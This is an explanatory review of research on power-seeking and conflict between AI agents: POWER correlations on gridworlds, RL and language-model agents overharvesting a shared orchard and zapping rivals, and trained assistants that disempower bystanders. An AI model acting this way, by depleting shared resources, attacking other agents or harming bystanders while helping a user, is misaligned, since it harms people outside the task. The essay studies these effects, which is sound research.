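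They say that independent goals led "quite consistently" to competition across their experiments, and they consider the effect fairly robust. But they don't say how many experiments gave a negative α, how many gave a positive one, or how they chose which to present. Two worlds are enough to refute the idea that agents with unrelated goals must be indifferent to each other, but not to establish what happens by default.

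All the reported experiments also gave every joint state its own reward, drawn from a uniform distribution. Harris and Suo point out that real rewards are sparser and often follow a power law, where a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest. A person looking for a job, for instance, doesn't care about most of the places a stranger might be standing, while an agent on this grid gets a different reward every time the other agent moves. It would be useful to know whether α stays negative when most joint states are worth nothing to either agent.

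Harris and Suo would also like to see other choices varied, including A's seed policy, which was always random, and the form of physical contact, since the no-overlap rule was the simplest they could think of. They also suggest checking whether other sudden changes appear at high discount factors. Most of all, they want to find settings in which the misalignment doesn't occur, because these might suggest how to prevent it. They write that it would be good news if they were wrong about how robust the effect is.

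The last part of *Experiments in instrumental convergence* introduces POWERplay, the toolkit for calculating POWER, which other researchers can use to check the results. *Power Seeking (AI)*, an index of forum posts on the subject, dates the toolkit's release to 24 October 2022, twelve days after the first post in the series. The toolkit comes with stored results and can regenerate any figure from the posts. Harris and Suo hoped that a graduate student who knew some Python could start reproducing their experiments within an hour and have new results within a week.

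No independent group appears to have published a replication. Rerunning POWERplay would confirm that the code produces the published figures, but it would also repeat any errors in the code, so a separate implementation would be a better test. For very short-sighted agents, even that may be unnecessary, because only the next step matters and one can estimate H's POWER by hand.

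## Why does a conflict appear when the agents can pass through each other?

Agents that can share a cell still affect each other because each step by one changes the rewards the other faces, as Harris and Suo point out in a footnote to their third post. This explains why the agents are coupled, but not why the coupling would hurt H, since the new rewards are no lower on average than the old ones.

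A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose H can go left or right, A can go up or down, and H's goal happens to give it these rewards:

| | A goes up | A goes down |
|---|---|---|
| H goes left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| H goes right | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If A could only go up, H would go left and get 0.9. If A could only go down, H would go right and get 0.5. The average of these two is 0.7. When A can do either, and H has learned to expect each half the time, going left averages 0.5 and going right averages 0.55, so H goes right. A hasn't taken any of the four rewards, but H does worse because it can't adjust its move to A's.

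The same is true for any numbers in the table. H's best row average can never be higher than the average of the best entries in each column, and it is usually lower. H may still prefer a free A to an A stuck in one particular place (0.55 is better than the 0.5 H gets if A can only go down). But H can't gain from A's freedom on average over the places where A might be stuck.

### The calculation for short-sighted agents

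We can calculate the size of this effect when γ is close to 0, because POWER is then just the expected reward on the next step. The calculation uses Harris and Suo's rewards and order of training, but it is not theirs. Suppose H has n options and A has k, counting staying put. There are then n × k possible next joint states, and each agent has a separate random reward between 0 and 1 for each state.

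A trains against H's frozen policy, so it knows which way H is about to go. That leaves k possible joint states, and A picks the one it likes best. The expected highest of k such random numbers is k/(k + 1), so

POWER_A = k/(k + 1)

The number of options H has, n, doesn't appear, which explains why H's position made almost no difference to A's POWER in the experiments with short-sighted agents.

H trained against an A that moved at random. Each of H's options was therefore worth the average of k random rewards, and H learned to pick the option with the highest average:

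POWER_H = E[the highest of n averages, each over k random rewards]

By the time POWER is measured, A chooses according to its own rewards instead of moving at random. These rewards are unrelated to H's, and over all the goals A might have, it is equally likely to pick each of its k options. So in this limit, H gets the same average reward as it would if A had never learned.

When n = 2 and A has one option, H chooses the better of two random rewards. The expected gap between them is 1/3, and the higher one is on average half that gap above 1/2, so H gets 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If A has two options, H chooses the better of two averages, each over two rewards. Averages vary less than single rewards, so the expected gap is only 7/30 and H gets 1/2 + 7/60 = 37/60. A's second option therefore lowers H's POWER by 3/60 and raises A's by 10/60, from 1/2 to 2/3.

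For larger numbers of options there is a convenient approximation:

POWER_H ≈ 1/2 + mₙ/√(12k)

Here mₙ is the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve, about 0.56, 0.85, 1.03 and 1.16 for n = 2, 3, 4 and 5. If H chose blindly, it would get 1/2, so the second term is what H gains by choosing. Giving A four times as many options cuts that gain by about half.

### Does it match the experiments?

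On the three-by-three grid, where an agent has three, four or five options, the calculation gives these values for H's POWER, with A's in the last row:

| | A in a corner | A on a side | A in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| H in a corner | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| H on a side | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| H in the centre | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| A's POWER | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

H's values fall from left to right in every row, while A's rise. Over all 81 joint states, the calculated correlation α is about −0.6, compared with about −0.5 in the experiment. The calculation also puts the three joint states that Harris and Suo singled out in the right order for H.

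The maze allows a check on individual values. A has three options in a corridor and four at a junction where three passages meet. If H also has four options in the cell Harris and Suo used for their comparison, the calculation gives about 0.67 with A in the corridor and 0.65 with A at the junction. They reported 0.680 and 0.653. Three options for H would give 0.64 and 0.62, which is too low. The reported values are slightly higher than the calculated ones, probably because their agents had γ = 0.1, not 0. This puts a tenth of the weight on later steps, when H can stay in a cell that has already turned out to be a good choice.

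H's POWER in the maze should be highest when H is at a junction and A is at a dead end, where A has only two options. Harris and Suo found H's maximum in joint states of this kind. The calculated value is about 0.71.

The same method shows why the effect on H changes sign when the agents have identical goals. H still picks the option with the higher average, but A then picks the better of the two remaining rewards for both of them. With two options each, H gets 47/60, compared with 37/60 when the goals are independent. A's second option now raises H's reward by 7/60 instead of lowering it by 3/60. Under Harris and Suo's way of mixing goals, the gain and the loss would cancel at β = 0.3.

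### The part that prediction plays

H loses reward only because it doesn't know what A will do next. If H knew A's goal and could work out A's reply to each of H's n moves, each move would lead to one known joint state. H would then choose the best of n rewards, which averages n/(n + 1) however many options A has. H would recover its whole loss, and A would still get k/(k + 1).

In game theory, a *leader* is a player who moves first and whose choice the other player then responds to. H is a leader because it commits to a policy that A will respond to, but it chooses that policy as if A would not respond.

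The table compares four versions of the short-sighted case, which differ only in what the agents expect of each other. The middle columns give the average rewards when each agent has two options, and the last column gives α on the three-by-three grid.

| What the agents expect | H's reward | A's reward | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| H foresees A's reply, and A knows H's move | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| H expects random moves, and A knows H's move (Harris and Suo's procedure) | 0.617 | 0.667 | −0.61 |
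| H expects A to stay put, and A knows H's move | 0.583 | 0.667 | −0.85 |
| Each expects random moves from the other | 0.617 | 0.617 | −0.96 |

The third version corresponds to a seed policy in which A never moves while H is learning. H then prepares for a single joint state per move and is right about A only one time in k. The rest of the time it gets 1/2 on average, the same as choosing blindly. When the agents are very short-sighted and have unrelated goals, a deterministic seed policy therefore hurts H by preparing it for the wrong situation, even though A isn't exploiting anything.

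In the last version, neither agent can predict the other, so each does worse when the other has more options. This makes α close to −1, even though neither agent has an advantage or benefits from the other's loss. A strongly negative α can therefore reflect only the agents' inability to predict each other.

The definition of POWER also matters. In the short-sighted case, Stavrianos and Turner's definition gives H a POWER of n/(n + 1) and A a POWER of k/(k + 1), so α is 0. The negative correlation therefore depends on Harris and Suo measuring H's POWER with a policy that H learned before A learned its own. If people would adapt to an AI, the effect should be weaker. One could test this with POWERplay by letting H learn again against A's final policy and recalculating α.

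### Independent goals are not enough

Suppose each agent's reward depends only on its own cell. The agents still have unrelated goals and random rewards, move on the same grid, pass through each other and train in the same order. The two entries in each row of the table at the start of this section would then be equal. Averaging over A's moves would lose nothing, and H would get n/(n + 1) whatever A does.

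A has no effect on H at any discount factor. As with any uncoupled agents, α is exactly 0, because the joint states pair each of H's cells with each of A's exactly once. Instrumental misalignment by default therefore requires each agent's reward to depend on the other's position, in addition to independent goals.

One can see the same thing over the long run in the class of games that Etesami studies, where each player moves independently and sees only its own state. If the players keep to fixed policies, the share of time they spend in a joint state is the product of the shares they spend in its two parts. Simplified to cells on a grid, H's long-run average reward is

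Σᵢ Σⱼ h(i) · a(j) · R_H(i, j)

where h(i) is the share of time H spends in cell i and a(j) is the share A spends in cell j. A can't change h(i), because it can't get in H's way. It affects H only by changing how much weight each of H's rewards receives. If R_H doesn't depend on j, the shares a(j) add up to 1 and A drops out altogether. Harris and Suo's agents see the whole joint state and can react to each other's positions, so this neat product doesn't hold for them, but the channel is the same.

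The coupling can also vary in strength. Suppose each agent's reward is an equal mix of two random numbers, one for its own cell and one for the joint state. By the same approximation as before, α for short-sighted agents on the three-by-three grid is then only about −0.16. Harris and Suo's experiments use the strongest coupling, in which every step by one agent completely reshuffles the other's rewards.

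Few real goals seem to work like that. A commuter may care a little which carriage a talkative colleague gets into, but mostly cares about getting to work. Many goals do depend on what others are doing, though, even when nobody can physically block anyone else. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) gives the example of radio users who each keep a queue of packets and choose a transmission power. Each queue depends only on its own user's state and action. But if several users transmit at high power at once, they interfere with each other, and fewer transmissions succeed.

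In the radio example, more power from a neighbour causes harmful interference even if you know about it in advance. On the grid, however, a step by A is as likely to raise H's rewards as to lower them. If H knew where A was going, it could do as well with A nearby as far away, depending on H's goal.

### Is this competition?

A negative α is enough to make the agents competitive in Harris and Suo's sense of the word. It is less clear whether they are competitive in the ordinary sense.

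The agents have a real disagreement about how free A should be. With two options each, H would gain 1/20 if it could confine A to one option before the next move, and A would lose 1/6. H would have this reason to confine A even though nothing in its goal is directed against A. People who worry that unrelated goals can lead to conflict have something very close to this in mind, and it is the best argument for the name.

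But the conflict isn't zero-sum, because when A gets its second option, it gains more than three times as much reward as H loses. The two agents' combined reward rises from about 1.17 to 1.28, so if they could make a deal, A could compensate H in full and still come out ahead. They also aren't depleting a shared stock.

The disagreement is also one-sided. H wants A to have fewer options, but A doesn't care how many H has, because it already knows what H will do. This is an odd result if we read H as a human and A as an AI, since only the human has a motive to restrict the other.

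The calculation applies to agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent goes wherever the next reward is highest and wouldn't give up any of that reward to reach a junction, where it would have more POWER later. So neither agent acts on its valuations, even though the two agents' valuations are opposed.

Other agents' freedom can also help you. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) reports that *Nash equilibrium* payoffs in two-player games have no fixed tendency to rise or fall with the number of strategies either player has. Two games from earlier show both effects. In matching pennies, if Odd can only show heads, Even wins every round, but Even's average payoff falls to 0 once Odd can show tails as well. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter whose partner can only hunt hare gets at most 2, but once the partner can hunt stag too, both can get 4.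 On Harris and Suo's grid, A's freedom helps H a great deal for particular pairs of goals. On average, though, it slightly hurts H, because H can't plan around A.

"Opposed valuations" seems an accurate name for this conflict, and "competition" a misleading one. H is like someone who shares a kitchen with an unpredictable housemate and would get more done if the housemate went out less often or left a note. If they were competing for something scarce, they would still be rivals after the housemate left a note.

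### What the calculation leaves out

None of this explains the results for far-sighted agents. At γ = 0.99, the next step carries only 1% of the weight in POWER, so the number of moves available to A at the start matters much less than how central A is in the maze.

The argument about A's learning also fails. H plans as if A moves randomly. That assumption is correct on average for a short-sighted A with unrelated goals, because each option is equally likely to be A's best. Over hundreds of steps it is wrong, because a random A wanders all over the maze, while the trained A that H meets may head for a joint state it likes and try to keep the world there.

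Poor prediction could still partly explain the α of −0.32 in that case. An A that starts in the centre can soon be almost anywhere, whereas a randomly moving A that starts in a dead end will probably stay near it for a while, so H can plan around it. This is only a guess. Retraining H against the finished A at γ = 0.99 would show how much of the −0.32 disappears.

The no-overlap rule needs a separate explanation because it makes one agent's available moves depend on where the other stands. Rewards that depend only on an agent's own cell would help isolate the rule's effect here too. With overlap allowed, they make α exactly 0, so if α differed from 0 after an experimenter forbade overlap, the rule would be responsible, apart from a slight shift that the missing joint states can cause on their own. Such rewards would also remove A's reason to keep H in the dead-end corridor, since A would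 no longer gain anything from H's position. A might still block the exit now and then, but only because its own reward led it to stand there.

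## When do agents that share a renewable resource use it up?

Nothing on Harris and Suo's grid runs out, so their agents never have to choose between taking something now and leaving it for later. Agents do face that choice when they share a *common-pool resource*, a stock that anyone can draw on and that shrinks with use. If the stock also renews itself, as fish and pasture do, each agent's harvest affects how much everyone can take in the future. Agents might then learn to overuse the stock without interacting directly. To tell whether they do, researchers have to observe trained agents' behavior, since a correlation between valuations can't show overuse.

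### The last apple

Most of these experiments take place in an orchard on a grid, where agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they step on. An apple can regrow only if other apples remain nearby, and it regrows sooner when there are more of them. Once the agents have stripped a patch, it stays bare until the game resets. The agent that eats an apple keeps the whole reward, but the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone.

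As a simplified example, suppose that leaving one apple uneaten yields b apples later, which N agents share equally. An agent gets 1 apple by eating it now and b/N by leaving it, so a selfish agent eats it whenever N exceeds b. The group, however, gains by waiting whenever b exceeds 1. If b = 4, three selfish agents would leave the apple, but five would each want to eat it, even though the group would then get one apple instead of four.

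The rule assumes that an apple one agent leaves stays on the tree. In practice another agent may eat it, so an agent might eat the apple even when N is smaller than b. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes this problem in a version of the orchard called HarvestPatch. An apple is "endangered" when it is the last one in its patch, and sparing it pays off only after a period of regrowth, and only if all the players spare it. That makes the last apple somewhat like the stag in the Stag Hunt. (Players in HarvestPatch can also fire a beam that costs the target 50 points and the shooter 1.)

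### Fighting over apples that always grow back

The early experiments gave agents a way to attack each other, so fighting and overuse are easy to confuse. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents in Gathering, a game in which they collected apples. Each agent could fire a beam, and an agent that was hit twice left the game for a set number of steps. Hitting a rival earned no reward, so the only benefit was time to collect apples alone.

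Leibo and colleagues varied how long an eaten apple took to reappear and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million training steps, they counted how often the agents fired. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or when a tag removed a rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful and removal was brief. When apples reappeared too fast for one agent to collect them all, the agents gained nothing from a rival's absence and didn't learn to attack.

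Firing is fairly good evidence that an agent is acting against its rival, because an agent that stops to aim is not collecting apples and benefits only if the other agent is removed. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, which Leibo and colleagues explain by noting that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples.

But agents can't overuse the apples in Gathering. Each apple reappears after a fixed time however many the agents have eaten, so eating more now doesn't reduce the future supply. Without the beam, the two agents would still have raced each other to the apples, but they would have had no reason to conserve them.

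### Twelve harvesters

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), apples grew back faster where the agents had left more of them. On each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples remained nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and no chance with none. These agents also had a beam that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps. Firing it earned no reward.

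A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. The learning algorithm can therefore find a restrained policy when one agent bears all the losses from its own overharvesting.

When twelve agents learned together on a larger map, apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes because the agents were still bad at finding them. Once the agents became good at it, they depleted the apples. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when they moved at random, and the orchard could be bare about 500 steps into an episode.

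From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its starting level. Perolat and colleagues found that the agents had learned to fight rather than to hold back. When apples were scarce, an agent could tag a rival, putting it in time-out, and eat what the rival would have eaten. With several agents in time-out at any moment, fewer were harvesting, and the apples had time to grow back. Aggression therefore reduced overuse here, at least as measured by the total harvest.

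The regrowth chances make it possible to put a rough number on b. Imagine a patch of nine spots, close enough together that each apple helps every empty spot, and suppose the agents eat everything except one apple. The eight empty spots then grow 0.08 apples per step between them. (If the agents always left five apples, the other four spots would grow 0.4 per step.) Perolat and colleagues' agents had a discount factor of 0.99, and at that rate a steady 0.08 apples per step is worth about 8 apples now. So b is about 8 for the last apple, or 0.7 for a short-sighted agent with γ = 0.9. Dividing by N gives what each agent can expect from leaving the apple, compared with the 1 it would get by eating it:

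| Number of agents | Value of leaving it, γ = 0.9 | Value of leaving it, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

A far-sighted agent would leave the last apple if it were alone but not if it were one of twelve, which matches the experiment. The table is optimistic because it assumes that no other agent eats the apple. With four far-sighted agents, leaving the apple is worthwhile only if each of the other three is at least 80% likely to leave it too.

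### Does overuse need contact?

The recovery in Perolat and colleagues' experiment depended on the tagging beam, but the collapse probably didn't. Early in training, the agents found no benefit in tagging and mostly stopped doing it, and the orchard collapsed while tagging was rare.

Perolat and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the beam from their large open map. They measured sustainability by the average time at which agents collect their apples, which is early if the agents eat everything at once. Without this form of direct interaction, sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended.

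In another of their experiments, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. The other eleven couldn't attack anyone, and they generally depleted the part of the map open to them, which was most of it.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test games for multi-agent learning, contains a harvest game with a similar "zap" action. Its designers trained some agents with a penalty for zapping. These "pacifists" never zap but still harvest unsustainably.

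The cleanest case is the fishery modelled in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021), where agents have no bodies and decide only how much effort to put into fishing. Each agent sees its own past efforts and rewards, but not the stock or the up to 63 other agents. Agents cannot tag or block each other, because they affect each other only through the number of fish. Under some of the conditions tested, the agents still failed to keep the stock alive.

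Some of that depletion came from a failure to coordinate rather than from selfish incentives. When the agents could also see an arbitrary repeating signal, such as the date, they could learn to fish in turns. The range of conditions in which they fished sustainably then grew by 46% on average, although their rewards worked as before.

This evidence is thin. The run without a beam is a single comparison on one map, and the pacifist agents were designed to test other agents, not to isolate the cause of depletion. No apple-harvest study with trained learners appears to have also let agents walk through each other, so they may still have blocked one another. Still, the findings agree that agents can exhaust a shared stock without attacking each other, and there is a clear reason why they would. An experiment that varied the beam and the regrowth rule separately would show how much each contributes.

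### How many harvesters are too many?

If the toy rule is roughly right, adding agents to a productive orchard should eventually ruin it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tried this with Commons Harvest, the Melting Pot harvest game. They trained one agent, then added others one at a time until there were seven, continuing training after each addition. They repeated the process five times.

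With two to four agents, the orchard stayed productive in all five runs. With five to seven, the agents quickly ate all the apples, and nothing could grow back. Willis and colleagues argue that this happens because the harvester gains the whole apple but bears a smaller share of the lost regrowth as the group grows. In the toy rule, b would be between 4 and 5.

The agents in Melting Pot's version can zap each other. Willis and colleagues don't discuss zapping, so their result doesn't show what would happen without it. Judging by Perolat and colleagues' comparison, the agents would probably still have depleted the orchard.

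This looks like overuse rather than a failure to coordinate, because the agents that faced a fifth harvester started from a good joint outcome and moved away from it. They began to eat more because it increased their rewards at first, but they were all worse off once they all did it. The test is imperfect because adding the fifth agent also changed the game they were playing.

Agents in the larger groups had also trained for longer in total, which may matter because Perolat and colleagues' orchard collapsed only after its agents had become skilled. The orchard also stayed the same size as the group grew, so there were fewer apples per agent. Training four agents for longer, or enlarging the orchard along with the group, would test whether the number of agents matters by itself.

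#### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues measured how strong the conflict is by making the agents share their rewards. Each agent keeps a fraction s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. At s = 1 the agents are fully selfish, and at s = 1/N, where N is the number of agents, they all receive the same amount and are effectively a team. The *self-interest level*, s*, is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate. A low s* means that agents have to share a large part of their rewards before they stop overusing the resource.

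In the toy rule, s* is b/N, so an agent leaves the apple whenever s is below b/N. It would keep only s of the apple by eating it now, but it still gets b/N by leaving it, because all agents later collect the same number of apples and each gives away as much as it receives.

To estimate s* for the real game, Willis and colleagues took seven agents that had already ruined the orchard and lowered s in steps. The group's total reward averaged 295 at s = 0.33 and rose to 540 at s = 0.29, and lowering s further didn't increase it. They conclude that s* is at least 0.29 and below 0.33. At s = 0.29, an agent still gains 2.5 times as much from eating an apple itself as from another agent eating it, so these agents can remain quite selfish. In Clean Up, where seven agents have to keep a river clean for apples to grow, s* is slightly lower, between 0.25 and 0.29.

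For seven agents, these values of s* imply that b is only a little over 2, about half the value suggested by the collapse at five agents. One likely reason is that b changes with the number of agents, since regrowth depends on how many apples are standing and seven agents leave fewer than four do. The sharing needed also depends on how the agents start. When Willis and colleagues began instead with agents trained alone, the group learned to cooperate even at an s slightly above s*, though more slowly. Agents seem to need more sharing to stop depleting the orchard than to avoid depleting it in the first place.

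### Newer agents

The problem persists in faster simulators. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several of these games in *SocialJax* so that training runs at least 50 times faster. In their open orchard, agents rewarded only for their own apples had a mean return of 67, compared with 420 when every agent received the group's reward. The selfish agents left an average of about one apple on the map, compared with about 24 for the agents with a common reward.

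Apples regrow slowly in this version. An empty spot has a 2.5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three remain nearby, 0.5% with two and 0.1% with one, so regrowth takes 1,000 steps on average when only one apple is nearby. The SocialJax games are based mainly on Melting Pot. Agents in the versions with separate rooms can zap intruders, and Guo and colleagues don't separate the effect of zapping from that of harvesting.

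They tested restrained and greedy agents together in an orchard and found that a single greedy agent was enough to do severe damage, because it usually ate the last apple in a patch. However, when all the others were restrained, an agent did better by being restrained too. Willis and colleagues ran a similar test in their version of the game and found that an agent did better by being greedy, whatever the others did. So it isn't settled whether the orchard is more like a Stag Hunt, where trust would be enough to sustain restraint, or a game in which a selfish agent has a reason to be greedy even when it can trust the others to be restrained. The answer may depend on how fast the apples regrow and how restrained the "restrained" agents are.

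*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in the orchard, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, instead of agents trained for it. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and had five attempts at the same orchard, each lasting up to 400 steps. The models weren't retrained between attempts, but they kept their own notes and a record of what they had seen. They were told that only their own points counted. They could block each other's way or zap each other, and a zap sent the target back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps.

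Every team stripped the orchard bare before time ran out. Claude Opus 5.5 made it last the longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. After the first attempt, one Claude agent noted that it should never take the last three apples of a patch. But the Claude teams' orchards lasted longest on the second attempt and ran out sooner after that, so experience made the overuse worse, as in Perolat and colleagues' experiment. From the third attempt on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back was pointless because others would strip the patches anyway.

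When one Claude agent played with four other models, the orchard disappeared as fast as it did without Claude. In one of these games, Claude's agent tried to stop the greediest player by force and noted afterwards, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." Several of these agents described the problem correctly in their notes, which shows that foreseeing the collapse isn't enough to prevent it. The experiment covers only three orchards per team, and zapping was possible in all of them, so it provides little evidence about the effect of direct contact.

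### Scarcity, regrowth and numbers

Danassis and colleagues' fishery shows how these three conditions combine. Let S be the size at which the stock settles if nobody fishes, and r its growth rate. If N agents all fish at a maximum effort of 1, they remove a fraction N/(2S) of the stock on each step. A stock that is nearly gone multiplies by eʳ per step. It can therefore survive even this treatment if

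(1 − N/(2S)) · eʳ > 1, which is the same as S > N / (2(1 − e⁻ʳ))

If S is N/2 or less, the agents catch every fish on the first step. Danassis and colleagues call these two thresholds the limit of sustainable harvesting and the limit of immediate depletion.

With r = 1, the fish stock survives any level of effort if S is more than about 0.79 per agent, and maximum effort wipes it out immediately if S is 0.5 per agent or less. With slower growth, at r = 0.25, S must be more than 2.26 per agent for the stock to survive any level of effort. Doubling the number of agents doubles the total S at both thresholds. Between the two thresholds, the stock survives only if the agents learn to limit their effort.

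Agents can also overuse a stock without using it up. Just above the safe threshold, greedy agents keep the stock so low that fishing yields little. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites older economic models by Dutta and Sundaram in which users who each look after themselves can end up with less in total than was possible, even though the resource survives. Researchers who only check whether the resource is gone would therefore miss some overuse.

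### Far-sightedness

A short-sighted agent may destroy a resource even when it is the only user. In the table above, a single agent with γ = 0.9 would eat the last apple because the regrowth comes too late to matter to it. Making the agent more far-sighted solves this problem, but not the one caused by sharing. Even an agent that values the future as much as the present gets only b/N from leaving an apple, so it will eat the apple if N is larger than b.

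Far-sightedness may even make agents worse at sharing a resource when they can attack each other. In Gathering, agents with a higher discount factor fired their beams more. Leibo and colleagues think this is because tagging a rival brings a reward only later, when the attacker has the apples to itself. The patience that helps a lone owner conserve a resource could therefore lead an agent to drive others away from a shared one.

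### Keeping others out

An agent that can keep others away from part of the resource has a reason to look after that part, since it will collect the later apples itself. In the toy rule, N falls to 1 inside its territory. When Perolat and colleagues gave a beam to only one of the twelve agents, that agent guarded a small area, kept a healthy stock of apples there, and earned more than the agents that roamed the rest of the map.

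Exclusion is less useful to the group when every agent tries it. In a comparison of tagging and non-tagging policies late in training, an agent always got more reward by tagging, so all twelve had a reason to tag. But the group collected the most when only five of them did.

Walls can partly replace tagging. In the two-room version of SocialJax, a single greedy agent could not do severe damage, because after stripping one room it still had to find its way into the other. Agents there could also reach good results while giving another agent's apple only three quarters of the weight of their own, whereas in the open orchard they had to weight them equally. If each agent had its own walled plot, tagging would be unnecessary, and the resource would no longer be shared.

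When agents have to win their own territory, they can end up with very unequal harvests. Perolat and colleagues built maps with four regions and gave all the agents beams. The harvest was less equal where a region had only one entrance and was easy to defend. On one of these maps, apples grew faster in one region than in the others, and the first agent to learn how to keep rivals out stayed ahead for the rest of training.

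## Can an agent harm a bystander it has no goal against?

An agent can do serious harm for almost no gain, unlike harvesters that strip an orchard and at least get the apples they eat. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a gridworld where two agents each have to make a box. Both need the same key to use the factory. An agent that has finished its box can leave with the key or return it on the way out, which loses it 1 point. When the first agent learned from its own reward alone, it left with the key and scored −24. The second agent could not make its box and scored −123. If the first agent returned the key, the scores were −25 and −33.

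In another version of the experiment, the second agent arrives only after the first has left, so the two can't block or push each other. The first agent still takes the key. It isn't acting against a rival, because it saves the same point whether or not another agent comes after it.

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether an assistant built to help people is safer than that agent, which was indifferent to everyone else. The experiment places three agents on a grid. Two of them, the *user* and the *bystander*, stand for people. Each gets a reward of 1 for reaching its own goal and nothing otherwise, so neither person's reward depends on the other's. The third is an assistant that learns to help the user. A revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a theorem and many more test worlds.

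### Measuring influence

The assistant's usual objective in these experiments is the user's *empowerment*, the older relative of POWER mentioned earlier. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because it is good to have options. Empowerment puts a number on this by measuring how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes:

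E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, or how many bits an observer would learn about the action by seeing that state. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) the agent could use to choose its action.

If every move succeeds, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about, so an agent that can't move or change anything has an empowerment of zero. For a single move on the three-by-three grid, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in a corner and log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, in the centre. The centre therefore scores highest, as it did with POWER, but this calculation uses no rewards.

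Empowerment is attractive as an objective for assistants because an assistant can increase a person's options without guessing what the person wants. Researchers have also applied it outside gridworlds. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important design decisions to the programmer.

However, a person can have wide influence without being able to get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment may give a person wide influence over things irrelevant to all their possible goals, even when it could have let them reach every one of those goals. A bystander might likewise lose the one cell it needs and keep nearly all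 its empowerment. Someone with no empowerment, though, can't steer towards one goal rather than another, because their actions affect nothing.

Yang and colleagues estimate a person's empowerment by simulation. For each first action the person could take, they run the simulation many times, with everyone moving at random after that action, and record where the person is after three steps. They then calculate how much information the final position gives about the first action, treating all first actions as equally likely.

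Treating all actions as equally likely can understate the influence of someone who is nearly trapped. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. The agent can bring about two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but the shortcut gives less than 0.1 bits. The error is smaller on a grid. An agent with five actions, four of which leave it where it is, would score 0.72 bits instead of 1.

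The three-step horizon seems a more serious limitation. A box that seals a corridor four cells away has no effect on the estimate until the bystander gets closer. Because every agent moves at random in the simulation, the estimate also leaves out what the trained assistant would do next.

Yang and colleagues measure harm by subtracting the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant from its empowerment with a reference assistant that acts at random. If the result is positive, the trained assistant has *disempowered* the bystander. This difference is better evidence of harm than the POWER correlation α because it compares the same world with two assistants.

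### When help for one person costs another

The theorem in the revised paper concerns *trade-off actions*, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. It states that the assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses these actions so often that the bystander loses more from them than it gains from the assistant's other actions.

As a simplified example, suppose the bystander loses 0.3 bits from each trade-off action and gains at most 0.1 bits from any other action. The bystander then loses on average if the assistant chooses trade-off actions more than a quarter of the time.

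Put this way, the theorem is close to arithmetic. It shows that an assistant can harm a bystander even if the user and the bystander have no conflicting goals, as long as the actions that help the user most also tend to hurt the bystander. That is quite likely in a cramped space, where a box moved out of the user's way may end up in the bystander's. We can't use the theorem to predict how often a trained assistant will choose trade-off actions.

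### A hundred random layouts

To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built a set of test worlds called Disempower-Grid. In the main experiment, a program generated 100 random five-by-five grids of walls and boxes for each of four levels of assistant ability. At the lower levels, the assistant has a body and can move the boxes next to it. At the higher levels, it has no body and can move any box on the grid. The most capable assistant can also freeze the bystander.

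Yang and colleagues trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1.25 million steps in 50-step episodes. They trained it to maximise either the user's empowerment, without knowing anyone's goal, or the user's chance of reaching a goal that the assistant knew. Neither objective included the bystander.

The trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on its objective and its abilities. With 100 layouts per condition, chance could shift the lower figure by about 9 percentage points and the upper one by about 4, which is too little to explain the difference between them.

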